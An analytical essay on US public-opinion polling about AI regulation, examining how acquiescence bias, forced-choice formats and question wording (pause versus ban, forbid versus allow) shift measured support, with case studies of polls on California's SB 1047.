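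One way to measure acquiescence is to ask about a statement and its opposite. The Sentience Institute, a research group, did this in 2023 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, describe how they questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July. Two of the statements were:

- "I support government regulation that slows down AI development."
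- "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development."

Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A consistent person who gives 6 to the first statement should give 2 to its opposite, so the two answers should add up to 8, as should the averages across respondents.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 4.90 for the supporting statement and 3.40 for the opposing one, on a scale where 4 is neutral. These add up to 8.30, whereas perfectly opposite answers would add up to 8. If acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement) raised both averages equally, it added 0.15 to each, and the corrected average for support is 4.75, still above neutral.

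A shift of 0.15 on a seven-point scale is small. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, it would raise the share who agree by about 3 percentage points. An average can hide individual inconsistency, because a person who agrees with both statements cancels out one who disagrees with both. But acquiescence doesn't seem to have produced the support for slowing AI in this survey.

Other evidence also suggests that voters don't simply agree with whatever statement they are shown. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports voters' reactions to a statement by the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI perhaps the best thing our civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation. Only 32% agreed, and 31% disagreed.

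So acquiescence probably explains only a small part of the very high figures in AIPI's June survey, where 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. A larger reason is that respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for an off switch. They also didn't have to say who would control it. Another statement, with 84% agreement, said both that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. Someone who agreed with only one of these claims had no good way to answer.

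Pew recommends that pollsters offer a choice between alternative statements instead. (Its use of the term "forced choice" can be confusing. In an experiment that Pew Research Center (2019) ran with 4,581 adults, it meant answering yes or no to every item on a list, as opposed to ticking all that apply. That study tells us nothing about whether people should rate policies or choose between them.)

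AIMS percentages also can't be compared directly with those from polls that count all respondents, because Pauketat and colleagues calculate agreement only among people who had an opinion. By that method, Verasight's 67% would be 80%.

### What predicted support for slowing and for banning

Bullock and colleagues combined the AIMS answers into two scores. The score for slowing AI used the two statements above, with the opposing one reverse-scored, and a statement supporting public campaigns to slow development. The score for banning used three proposals: a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on AI that can have feelings.

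Average support was almost the same, at 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for banning. The correlation between the scores was 0.64 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who wanted to slow AI down mostly wanted the bans too. Ratings like these show little of the wide gap between policies that appears when people have to choose.

The researchers then estimated how support changed with people's trust and their sense of risk, holding the other factors and demographics constant. The figures below show how many standard deviations support changes when somebody is one standard deviation higher on each factor. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.

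| Factor | Support for slowing | Support for banning |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as dangerous | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear effect |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived danger predicted support far better than any other factor. Demographics alone explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived danger to 46%. The pattern was much the same for slowing and banning, which suggests that both scores largely measure how worried people are about AI.

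The connection between perceived danger and support for a ban may be weaker than it looks. Respondents rated the danger by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and they rated all three ban proposals the same way, with no reversed versions. Someone who tends to agree with statements would score high on both, which would inflate the connection. The score for slowing includes a reversed statement, so this tendency affects it less, which might partly explain why perceived danger predicts it less well. The researchers ran a statistical check and found no sign of a serious problem, but they say such checks aren't definitive.

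Trust in government on its own had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trust the government on AI also tend to trust companies and AI systems, which makes them less keen on restrictions. Among people who trust the industry equally, those who trust the government more are more supportive of regulation.

Because this was a single survey with no experiment, it can't show that fear of AI causes support for a ban. People who already want a ban may be more willing to agree that AI is dangerous.

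### What a forced choice hides

Ratings measure which policies people find acceptable, while forced choices measure which they prefer. AIPI's three paired questions can rank the ban, the mandate and no regulation, but they can't show which of these a person finds acceptable. Two people who both rank the mandate first, the ban second and no regulation last would answer all three questions identically, even if one would be content with a ban and the other thinks it would be a disaster, only slightly better than no regulation.

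The 66% who preferred the mandate to the ban in AIPI's poll include both people who would accept a ban and people who would strongly oppose one. A legislator building a coalition would need to know how many there are of each to judge whether a ban could serve as a fallback. Separate ratings of each policy can show this, though they can't distinguish between two policies that a person supports equally.

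A forced choice also counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. Verasight's survey recorded strength of feeling, with 36% strongly favouring the pause, 31% somewhat favouring it, 11% somewhat opposing it and 5% strongly opposing it. AIPI's pairs have no such scale. Perhaps most of the 66% who chose the mandate leaned only slightly towards it, while the 21% who chose the ban felt strongly. If so, politicians might hear more from the ban's supporters, who would be more likely to write letters and to vote on the issue.

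Forced choices can have their own bias, because people who fill in a survey themselves tend to pick options near the top of a list, according to Pew Research Center. AIPI's published questions always list the mandate as option B. If respondents saw that order, it would have worked against the mandate, which still won.

Pollsters could avoid much of the trouble by asking the same people to rate each policy and then to choose between them. FLI could partly make up for not asking people to choose by using its existing data to count those who strongly supported heavy regulation but only somewhat supported a pause, since they have in effect made a choice. It couldn't tell which policy people preferred if they gave both the same rating.

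The better format also depends on the decision the poll is meant to inform. If Congress voted on the Sanders–Casar bill, the alternative would be existing law, so the most useful poll would describe existing law and ask people whether they preferred it or the bill. If there were a rival bill with a safety mandate and no pause, AIPI's question, which asks people to choose between a mandate and a ban, would be a better guide.

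## How the wording of a ban changes support

Two polls in April 2023, soon after FLI's open letter, asked Americans about pausing AI for about six months. In one, 69% supported a pause, while in the other only 24% said yes.

Poll questions about a ban can vary in the verb they use, which AI systems the ban covers, how long it lasts, what would end it, and whether they mention who supports it. Most polls differ on several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one changed the result. The only published experiment on the wording of an AI pause seems to be from 2023, and it varied what respondents were told about the supporters and their arguments.

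### Mentioning who supports a pause

On 3 April, the polling firm YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked them whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% supported it strongly and 28% somewhat, while 13% opposed it and 18% took no side.

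These respondents learned why the signers wanted a pause, but not why anyone might object. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April and randomly gave each person one of three versions:

| What people read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its signers' fears | 61% | 19% |
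| The letter, the fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

(Some accounts give 58% for the version without context, probably because of rounding.)

Respondents were randomly assigned to read one version, so the groups should have differed only by chance in age, politics, interest in AI and everything else. They also answered in the same week, after the same earlier questions. A gap too large to be due to chance would therefore have to come from the wording.

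YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried. The results fit that conclusion, but the groups were small. With about 333 people per version, the gap between two versions has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, and weighting makes it somewhat wider. The 4-point rise from adding the letter is compatible with no effect or with an effect of 11 points. YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference. Its first poll was easily large enough for that, but everyone in it got the same text.

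Before answering the question about a pause, people in the second poll rated how likely AI and eight other causes were to end the human race, so even those given the version with no context had already been asked about the danger. A sentence about "profound risks" may not add much after that. The same poll suggests that naming a danger can matter a good deal. Of its respondents, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Logically, the general worry should be at least as common as the specific one.

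The experiment also can't separate the effect of the letter's signers from the effect of its warning, since the two appeared together. To measure the effect of naming 1,000 technology leaders, a pollster would need a version of the question that gives the warning without mentioning them.

Pollsters can also balance a question by asking whether people "support or oppose" a policy instead of only whether they support it. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews conflicting evidence on whether this changes answers. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser concluded in 1981 that adding "oppose" makes little or no difference when the option to oppose is already obvious. A 1982 review found that people choose an answer more often when it appears alone than next to a contrasting one. All three of YouGov's versions used "support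 or oppose", so its experiment did not test this effect.

### The same words, eight points apart

YouGov's second poll included the original wording, and support for the pause was 61%, down from 69% with the same wording in its first poll a few days earlier. This 8-point difference is larger than the difference between any two versions in the experiment. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points.

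The first poll covered all adults, while the second covered only citizens. The question about the pause came before any mention of extinction in the first poll and after it in the second. News coverage of the letter may also have faded, or critics may have had time to reply. People don't seem to have become less alarmed, since 46% in both polls were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

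In YouGov's second poll, removing the letter from the question lowered support by about 4 points, with a wide margin of error. Support was 12 points lower in the version without context (57%) than in the first poll (69%), but the other 8 points had nothing to do with the question's wording. If YouGov had not repeated the original wording in the second poll, readers could easily have attributed the whole drop to the letter.

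This is a reason for caution about the next poll, which is often cited as a fairer test. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, report a survey that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and that "other technology leaders" opposed it. YouGov's version with both sides was uneven because it set more than 1,000 leaders against unnamed critics.

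In this survey, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Elsey and Moss think their more neutral wording may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. That may be part of the reason, but they also offered a neutral answer. When YouGov presented both sides, 20% of respondents took no side, compared with 24% in this survey. If the people who did take a side had split as they did for YouGov, the extra neutral answers would have lowered support only from 60% to 57%. The wording, the sample and other differences would account for the remaining 6 points or so.

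Elsey and Moss recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered. The model estimates how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits, predicts the answer of each kind of person, and weights each prediction by that group's share of the population. It can't correct for ways in which Prolific users differ from other people with the same traits.

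Although these polls differ by 9 points, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all of them, whether or not respondents were given the critics' case.

### Showing people a longer argument

A sentence about a letter is a weak dose of persuasion. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of threats to human survival, tried stronger doses in April 2023. It asked 300 Americans on Prolific about a moratorium, showed them a news item about the dangers of AI, and asked them again. Each item went to a group of 50. (The write-up lists seven items, which would need 350 people, so some of the group sizes may be slightly off.)

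The question was whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. People could answer yes, no or maybe. On average, the share saying yes rose from 24% to 39%, and the share saying no fell from 39% to 27%.

That is a much bigger change than the 4 points in YouGov's experiment, but this study is weaker evidence of cause. It describes no control group, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer after watching something unrelated, or just from being asked twice. Some of the items also argued for the pause that the question asked about. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained on CNN why AI experiments must pause, and another was a TIME essay that called for shutting AI down. Participants who were asked the question again after seeing an argument for saying yes could guess what the researchers hoped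 to find.

The results for single items are even less reliable. The highest share saying yes was 54%, or 27 people in a group of 50, after items from CNN and CNBC. The share saying yes fell after a Fox News article.

The study also measured only immediate reactions, so it can't show whether people still wanted a pause a week later or after hearing the other side.

### What the ban covers

Before participants saw any news item, 24% in the Observatory's study supported a pause, compared with 57% for YouGov's version without context. Among those who took a side, support was 38% and 72%, respectively. Elsey and Moss also recruited on Prolific that month and found 67% support among those who took a side, so the use of Prolific is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

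One possible reason is that YouGov's phrase "some kinds of AI development" lets people decide for themselves which kinds to pause. Someone who dislikes fake videos can support a pause on AI that makes them, and someone who fears for their job can support a pause on AI that might replace them. "Systems more advanced than GPT-4" is a single target, which many people in April 2023 would have known little about.

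The "maybe" option is another possible reason for the gap. In YouGov's first poll, 69% supported a pause, but 28% supported it only somewhat, and many of them might have said "maybe" if they could. Still, the 41% who strongly supported a pause is well above the Observatory's 24%.

A narrow target is not always less popular than a vague one. In a separate survey of 1,484 Americans on Prolific, the proposed pause had the broadest target of all, and more people opposed it than supported it. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research," which set no time limit and made no exceptions, such as for medical research. Before answering, they could view the case for a pause in two short videos of experts warning about extinction and links to two open letters, but they were given no case against it.

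The survey is limited because Prolific matched the sample to the population only by age, sex and ethnicity, and respondents had to agree to the publication of their answers alongside personal details such as age and employment. Its result is interesting mainly because the ban on further research in the Searchlight poll was unpopular too. People may associate "research" with science in general and "development" or "more powerful systems" more with products from large companies, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

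In written comments on the Prolific survey, a good number of people said they would support a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up. YouGov's original wording mentioned that the letter wanted a pause "world-wide", while its version without context didn't say where the pause would apply. Bullock and colleagues wrote "global" into two of their three proposed bans, but not into the one on AI smarter than humans. AIPI's question was about American regulation. If people care as much about China as those comments suggest, adding or removing the word "global" could change support noticeably.

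A more common way to limit a ban is by how capable the AI is. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey covers systems more powerful than existing ones, which includes next year's ordinary products. A ban on smarter-than-human AI would still allow many of those products, so it should appeal to people who like today's chatbots and want better ones. In the survey, 63% chose the ban on more powerful systems over no regulation, while 82% agreed with the statement about controlling smarter-than-human AI first.

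The 19-point gap could be due to the narrower ban in the statement about smarter-than-human AI, but it could equally be due to that statement's different verb, different end condition or lack of a competing policy.

### How long it lasts and what ends it

FLI's letter asked for a pause of *at least* six months. YouGov asked people whether they supported a six-month pause, which is a smaller commitment because it ends on a fixed date. The bans in the 2025 and 2026 polls in the table below have no fixed end date and last until somebody meets a condition.

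| Poll | Verb | What it covers | What ends it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, no context | Pause | Some kinds of AI development | Six months pass | 57% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Pause | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months pass | 24% yes |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Pause | AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | Stronger regulations | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute (2025) | Pause | Advanced AI | Proof of safety | 64% |
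| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Make illegal | AI more powerful than today's | Research proves it safe | 63% over no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should not build | AI smarter than humans | Companies show control | 82% |

In the table, support was slightly higher for the open-ended pauses polled in 2025 than for YouGov's six-month pause, even though an open-ended pause could have far greater downsides. But the 2025 polls came more than two years after YouGov's, and concern about AI could have grown enough in that time to hide a preference for a short pause.

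The conditions also differ greatly in how hard they are to meet. Congress could satisfy Verasight's by passing a law, perhaps within a year, while FLI's proof of safety may never come. Yet the two pauses were about equally popular. Perhaps people assume that a pause with any "until" clause is reasonable and will end, without considering the difficulty of the condition. If so, a ban with a nearly impossible condition could win about as much support as a short delay.

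People may also agree with a conditional ban for a reason that has little to do with stopping AI development. Few would say that companies should build AI they can't control. But a person can agree that control should come first while believing that companies already have it, and so not expect the ban to stop anything.

A pollster could measure these effects in one survey by writing two versions of each part of the question: "ban" or "pause", more powerful systems or smarter-than-human ones, six months or no fixed length, proof of safety or new regulations as the condition for ending early, and experts mentioned or not. These combine into 32 questions, and each respondent would get one at random. To find the effect of the verb, the pollster would compare everyone who read "ban" with everyone who read "pause". The other four parts average out because each version appears equally often in both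 groups. The pollster would use the same respondents to measure the effects of the other parts. With 5,000 people, each comparison would have 2,500 on each side and a margin of error of slightly under 3 points.

No such experiment on AI bans, or simpler split-sample test of how a pause is worded, seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The AI Policy Institute asked several questions in more than one framing in June 2026, but its eight framings were about federal oversight. Its two questions on banning local data centres described the ban in the same words but offered different alternatives.

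### Pausing, banning and not allowing

Unlike a ban, which requires a government, a pause can be a company's own decision. YouGov asked about a pause without specifying who would impose it, and Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have been thinking of a voluntary pause by companies. People who support that wouldn't necessarily support a law.

The Existential Risk Observatory asked separately whether laboratories should pause and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they didn't pause quickly. Before respondents saw the news items, 24% supported the pause and 22% supported the moratorium. Afterwards, the shares were 39% and 35%. Support for the government moratorium was therefore only 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

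Among those who wanted laboratories to pause voluntarily, 70% also wanted a government moratorium. They made up about 17% of the whole sample. Roughly another 5% of the sample wanted a moratorium without having said yes to a voluntary pause, perhaps because they thought a voluntary one would fail. Among people who said no to the voluntary pause, about 85% also said no to the moratorium. The question may have made the moratorium easier to accept by presenting government action as a last resort after companies had refused. A law that begins with a ban, as AIPI's does, might get less support.

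The verb can also change how drastic a policy sounds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who skims a question about larger systems may take "ban" to mean stopping AI altogether.

Survey researchers have studied a closely related effect since 1941, when Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy and another whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a later study of the effect, 75% said the government should not allow the speeches but only 54% said it should forbid them, even though not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent".

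People with mild opinions can produce this gap. Suppose that 54% of the public are firmly against the speeches, 21% are mildly against them, and 25% don't mind them. The mild opponents say no to allowing the speeches, because yes would sound like approval, and no to forbidding them, because yes would sound harsh. As a result, 54% say yes to forbidding the speeches and 25% say yes to allowing them, which matches Rugg's results.

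Later experiments support this account. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* used questions about the environment and ethnic groups to test whether the gap arises when people call their opinion to mind or when they turn it into one of the answers on offer. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* places the gap in the second step, where people with similar opinions answer "forbid" and "allow" questions differently. On this view, neither verb gives the true level of support, because the two verbs put the line between yes and no at different strengths of opinion.

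Several researchers, including Schuman and Presser, confirmed the effect. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pooled the results of all the forbid/allow research since 1940 and found that the effect was large on average but varied enormously from study to study. Kamoen and colleagues add that we should even expect the opposite result in some studies. Rugg's 21 points are therefore an example of how big the effect can be, and are not suitable for correcting other polls.

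Nobody seems to have compared "forbid" with "not allow" in questions about AI. According to the meta-analysis, the strength of people's opinions matters a lot, and most people's opinions about AI systems that don't exist yet are probably weak. The choice of verb could therefore make a considerable difference.

If the usual effect applies, polls that use words like "ban" or "illegal" understate how many people would refuse to allow AI. The effect might also explain some of AIPI's 19-point gap, because the statement about smarter-than-human AI was worded as withholding permission rather than as a ban.

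When a survey asks whether people agree with a statement such as "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence", their general tendency to agree would raise measured support, while reluctance to forbid things would lower it. The two effects could partly cancel out, and readers couldn't tell from the reported average how large either one was.

The verb may also affect the choice between a ban and certification. Mild opponents of powerful AI should find certification easier to support because it withholds permission instead of forbidding anything. In January 2025, certification beat the ban by 58% to 20%. If an effect as large as Rugg's had moved 21 points from certification to the ban, the ban would have won narrowly.

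The effect was probably modest, since AIPI's respondents read several sentences about each policy rather than a single verb. The June 2026 results also suggest this, because the mandate beat the ban by even more when the mandate had no approval step.

The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to arguments they read after answering. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, conducted in Polish with 655 people. Participants gave their opinion on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecuing in public places, and then read arguments on both sides. Their opinions changed more when the question was about forbidding the thing than when it was about allowing it. With the "forbid" wording, they also judged the arguments more evenly, instead of favouring those that matched their existing views.

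The result may not apply to AI, because barbecues are a very different subject and the participants in the first experiment were mostly students. If it does apply, a campaign over whether to ban larger systems would change more minds, in both directions, than a campaign over whether to allow them.

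## How the wording of a safety mandate changes support

A ban fits into a sentence or two, but a safety mandate has several parts, and pollsters rarely describe all of them:

- the test that a developer must run
- the certifier, who judges the result and may have the power to refuse a release
- the harms that the rules should prevent
- the penalty for breaking the rules
- the cost to companies and to people who use their products

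AIPI's descriptions of the mandate included no test, penalty or cost, so respondents had to guess at these parts or ignore them.

The parts of a bill that a poll question mentions can greatly affect support for it. In 2024, pollsters described one California bill in several ways, and support ranged from 28% to 78%.

### Harms named in the mandate but not in the ban

Both versions of AIPI's mandate named bioweapons and one other danger, while its ban named no particular harm. This could raise support for the mandate relative to the ban, because a specific danger can worry people more than a general one, as it did in YouGov's 2023 question about nuclear weapons and human extinction. Respondents may also infer that only the mandate deals with bioweapons, since only its description makes a promise about them. That inference is half true, because the ban would do nothing about models already on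 sale but would stop companies from building new ones that might be far more useful to a terrorist.

A fairer question would mention the same harms in both descriptions or in neither, but this change probably wouldn't reverse the result. In each survey, about a third of the people who chose the mandate would have had to switch to the ban to produce a tie.

Other questions from June 2026 suggest that naming harms has a smaller effect than that. The AI Policy Institute found 59% support for government testing aimed at cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and 65% for a formal review aimed at unspecified "serious risks". Listing the weapons didn't give the first proposal an advantage, although the two questions differ in other ways. Both questions also come before the ban in the published questionnaire. If respondents saw that order, they had already read about bioweapons more than once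 when they compared the ban with the mandate. Another mention would hardly have alarmed them, but it could still have made the mandate seem like the policy that addresses bioweapons.

Mentioning some harms might even increase support for the ban. Guardrails are a more natural answer to a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions than to an AI that evades human control, since that AI might evade the guardrails too. AIPI added the danger of AI evading human control in 2026, but the ban did about as well against the mandate as it had in 2025, so the addition can't have moved many worried people towards the ban.

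### Four descriptions of one California bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was above the estimated cost of any known model, according to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and keep the ability to shut it down. They would have certified their own compliance, and no official would have had to approve a model before release, so the bill mandated safety measures but did not require certification in the sense used here.

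It also changed while pollsters were asking about it. An early analysis by California Assembly staff describes a new state division that would oversee developers. On 15 August, legislators removed this Frontier Model Division and left enforcement to the state's attorney general, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains. They also narrowed the cases in which the attorney general could sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic had asked for both changes, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. (The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.)

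AIPI first polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July. Respondents read that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken precautions. They also read supporters' arguments, which mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies out of California, and hit small developers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use and modify) hardest. 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which reproduces the results.

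The case against the bill included the charge that its supporters were "fear mongering". This charge insulted the supporters instead of identifying a drawback of the bill, which may have made the opponents less persuasive.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled again on 4 and 5 August. *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reports 65% in support and 25% opposed. Both shares had risen because fewer people were unsure. Among those who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%, so opinion doesn't seem to have been shifting toward the bill. The American Prospect reports that a third AIPI poll, later in August, found 70% support.

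Between the second and third of these polls, the firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Respondents had read that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought companies might leave and take jobs with them.

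The question just before this one may also have affected support. Respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, an extraordinary forecast for a state that had about 18 million jobs at the time. They then rated how important it was for California to lead the industry. This gave them a possible economic loss to consider before they read about the bill.

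In September, the Economic Security Project, whose California branch also co-sponsored the bill, had YouGov ask 1,136 registered voters nationwide about it. This time respondents read only the case for the bill. They were told that companies would test their most powerful systems before release, and would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports 78% in support and 12% opposed. A May poll in California for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had used almost the same description and found 77% support, so the national sample probably doesn't explain the high figure.

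Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), agreed to write a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI put it to 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported SB1047 and 25% opposed it.

| What respondents read | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | Colson and Ball, September | YouGov, September |
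|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Safety tests and precautions | Obey state orders | Safety protocols, audits, certifying compliance | Tests before release, then safeguards |
| Regulator | None | New state agency | New state board, attorney general | Attorney general |
| Harms | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | None | Cyberattacks, bioweapons | Bioweapons, failure of power grid or financial system |
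| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm | Fines of tens of millions on small startups | Civil lawsuits | Attorney general may hold company accountable |
| Costs | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | None |
| Support–oppose | 59–20 | 28–46 | 62–25 | 78–12 |

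The stated drawbacks alone can't explain Bold Decision's result. AIPI's respondents in July also read that companies might leave California and that small developers would suffer, and they still backed the bill by almost three to one.

A bigger difference is that Bold Decision's description of the bill leaves out safety altogether, including the tests companies would have to run and why a state might require them. Respondents were told only about an agency that fines startups for disobeying bureaucrats, and perhaps surprisingly, 28% still supported the idea.

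The description of the penalty was also misleading, since few small startups can spend $100 million on training one model. The description of the new agency, the Frontier Model Division, was more accurate, although it exaggerated the agency's powers. The agency was still in the bill when Bold Decision conducted the poll, and legislators removed it three days after the interviews ended.

AIPI's July question helped the bill by not mentioning the division. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill separately in the same survey, the division had the least support, at 53%, and requiring safety measures had the most, at 74%. Neither side's polls mentioned the $100 million threshold. Mentioning it might have reassured people who were worried about small companies.

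### The push-poll accusation and the joint questionnaire

Wiener called Bold Decision's question a "manipulative push poll question" that described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was "really badly biased". The strategist thought AIPI's question was much fairer, though people could argue about which arguments it should have included. Teri Olle, who directed the Economic Security Project's California branch, noted that the poll hadn't produced a majority against the bill despite such leading wording.

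The Chamber replied that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. That partly justifies mentioning fines, but it doesn't explain why the question also mentioned small startups and bureaucrats. Rosenblatt did not comment before the article appeared.

A push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, in which the caller wants to spread a claim and has little interest in the answers. Bold Decision collected and reported answers, so its question is better described as leading than as a push poll. A campaign can use such a poll to learn which arguments might work, but the results don't show what voters think of the bill. The Economic Security Project's question leads respondents in the opposite direction and has the same limitation.

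Colson and Ball tried to settle the matter with a questionnaire they designed together. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post from the bill's supporters, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together so that neither side can easily dismiss the result. Opponents of the bill had a more serious objection than "fear mongering". They argued that it could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition and safety research.

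Among people who took a side, 71% supported the bill, close to the 75% and 72% in AIPI's own first two polls. So AIPI's earlier wording probably hadn't inflated support by much. Ball's help could correct only the wording, because AIPI still found respondents through online panels, and any bias in who answers those would have remained.

The phrase "certifying compliance" may have misled some respondents. Developers would have certified their own compliance, but respondents could easily have read the phrase as meaning approval by the state. The 62% is therefore poor evidence of whether the public supports government certification.

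Support looked weaker in the later questions. After reading more arguments from both sides, 54% of AI Policy Institute respondents agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. In that question, opponents also argued that laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. A third question listed well-known people and groups on each side, and support fell to 48%, with 33% siding with the opponents. The supporters listed included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

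Between the second and third questions, agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans (46% to 47%). Pelosi and Breed are both Democrats, so their names may well have influenced respondents in their own party. However, the third question also added objections about vague language and the burden on startups, so it is hard to be sure that the names caused the drop.

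The bill's side went from a 37-point lead to a 15-point lead within one questionnaire, and a real campaign would have months to shrink the lead. The fall from 62% to 48% doesn't mean that 14% of voters changed their minds, though, because one question was about support for the bill and the other was about whose arguments people agreed with.

Legislators passed the bill by wide margins at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Besides his point about smaller models, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mentioned neither the polls nor fines on startups in his veto message.

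*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a year later the governor signed SB 53, the state's current disclosure law, which also protects whistleblowers. When AIPI asked about individual elements of regulation, 67% of Californians had supported mandatory testing for catastrophic risks, which suggests that disclosure was not the part people wanted most.

### Letting people weigh the arguments first

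A one-sentence objection may be too short to change many minds. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave people far more to read in a 20-minute survey, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on what AI can do and what might go wrong, read a proposal, and rated arguments for and against it before giving their own view. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

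The proposal closest to certification was "pre-testing" for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would check that a program followed the law, protected data and did not treat some groups worse than others. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

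This description of certification is fuller than the one AIPI gave in January 2025 because it includes the test as well as the tester and the consequence of failing. But it doesn't address frontier models specifically, and the danger from a biased loan program is very different from the danger from a bioweapon.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% favoured pre-testing and 20% opposed it. In March 2024, 81% favoured it.

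Each of the five arguments against pre-testing convinced a majority of respondents, from 59% to 69%, but the five arguments in favour convinced more, from 77% to 84%. The opposing argument that testing would slow innovation and that companies would pass the cost on to consumers convinced 60%.

The objection that most respondents found convincing (69%) was that pre-testing would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power" and let them build their own bias into the tests. Since 79% favoured the proposal, at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) found this objection convincing but still favoured pre-testing.

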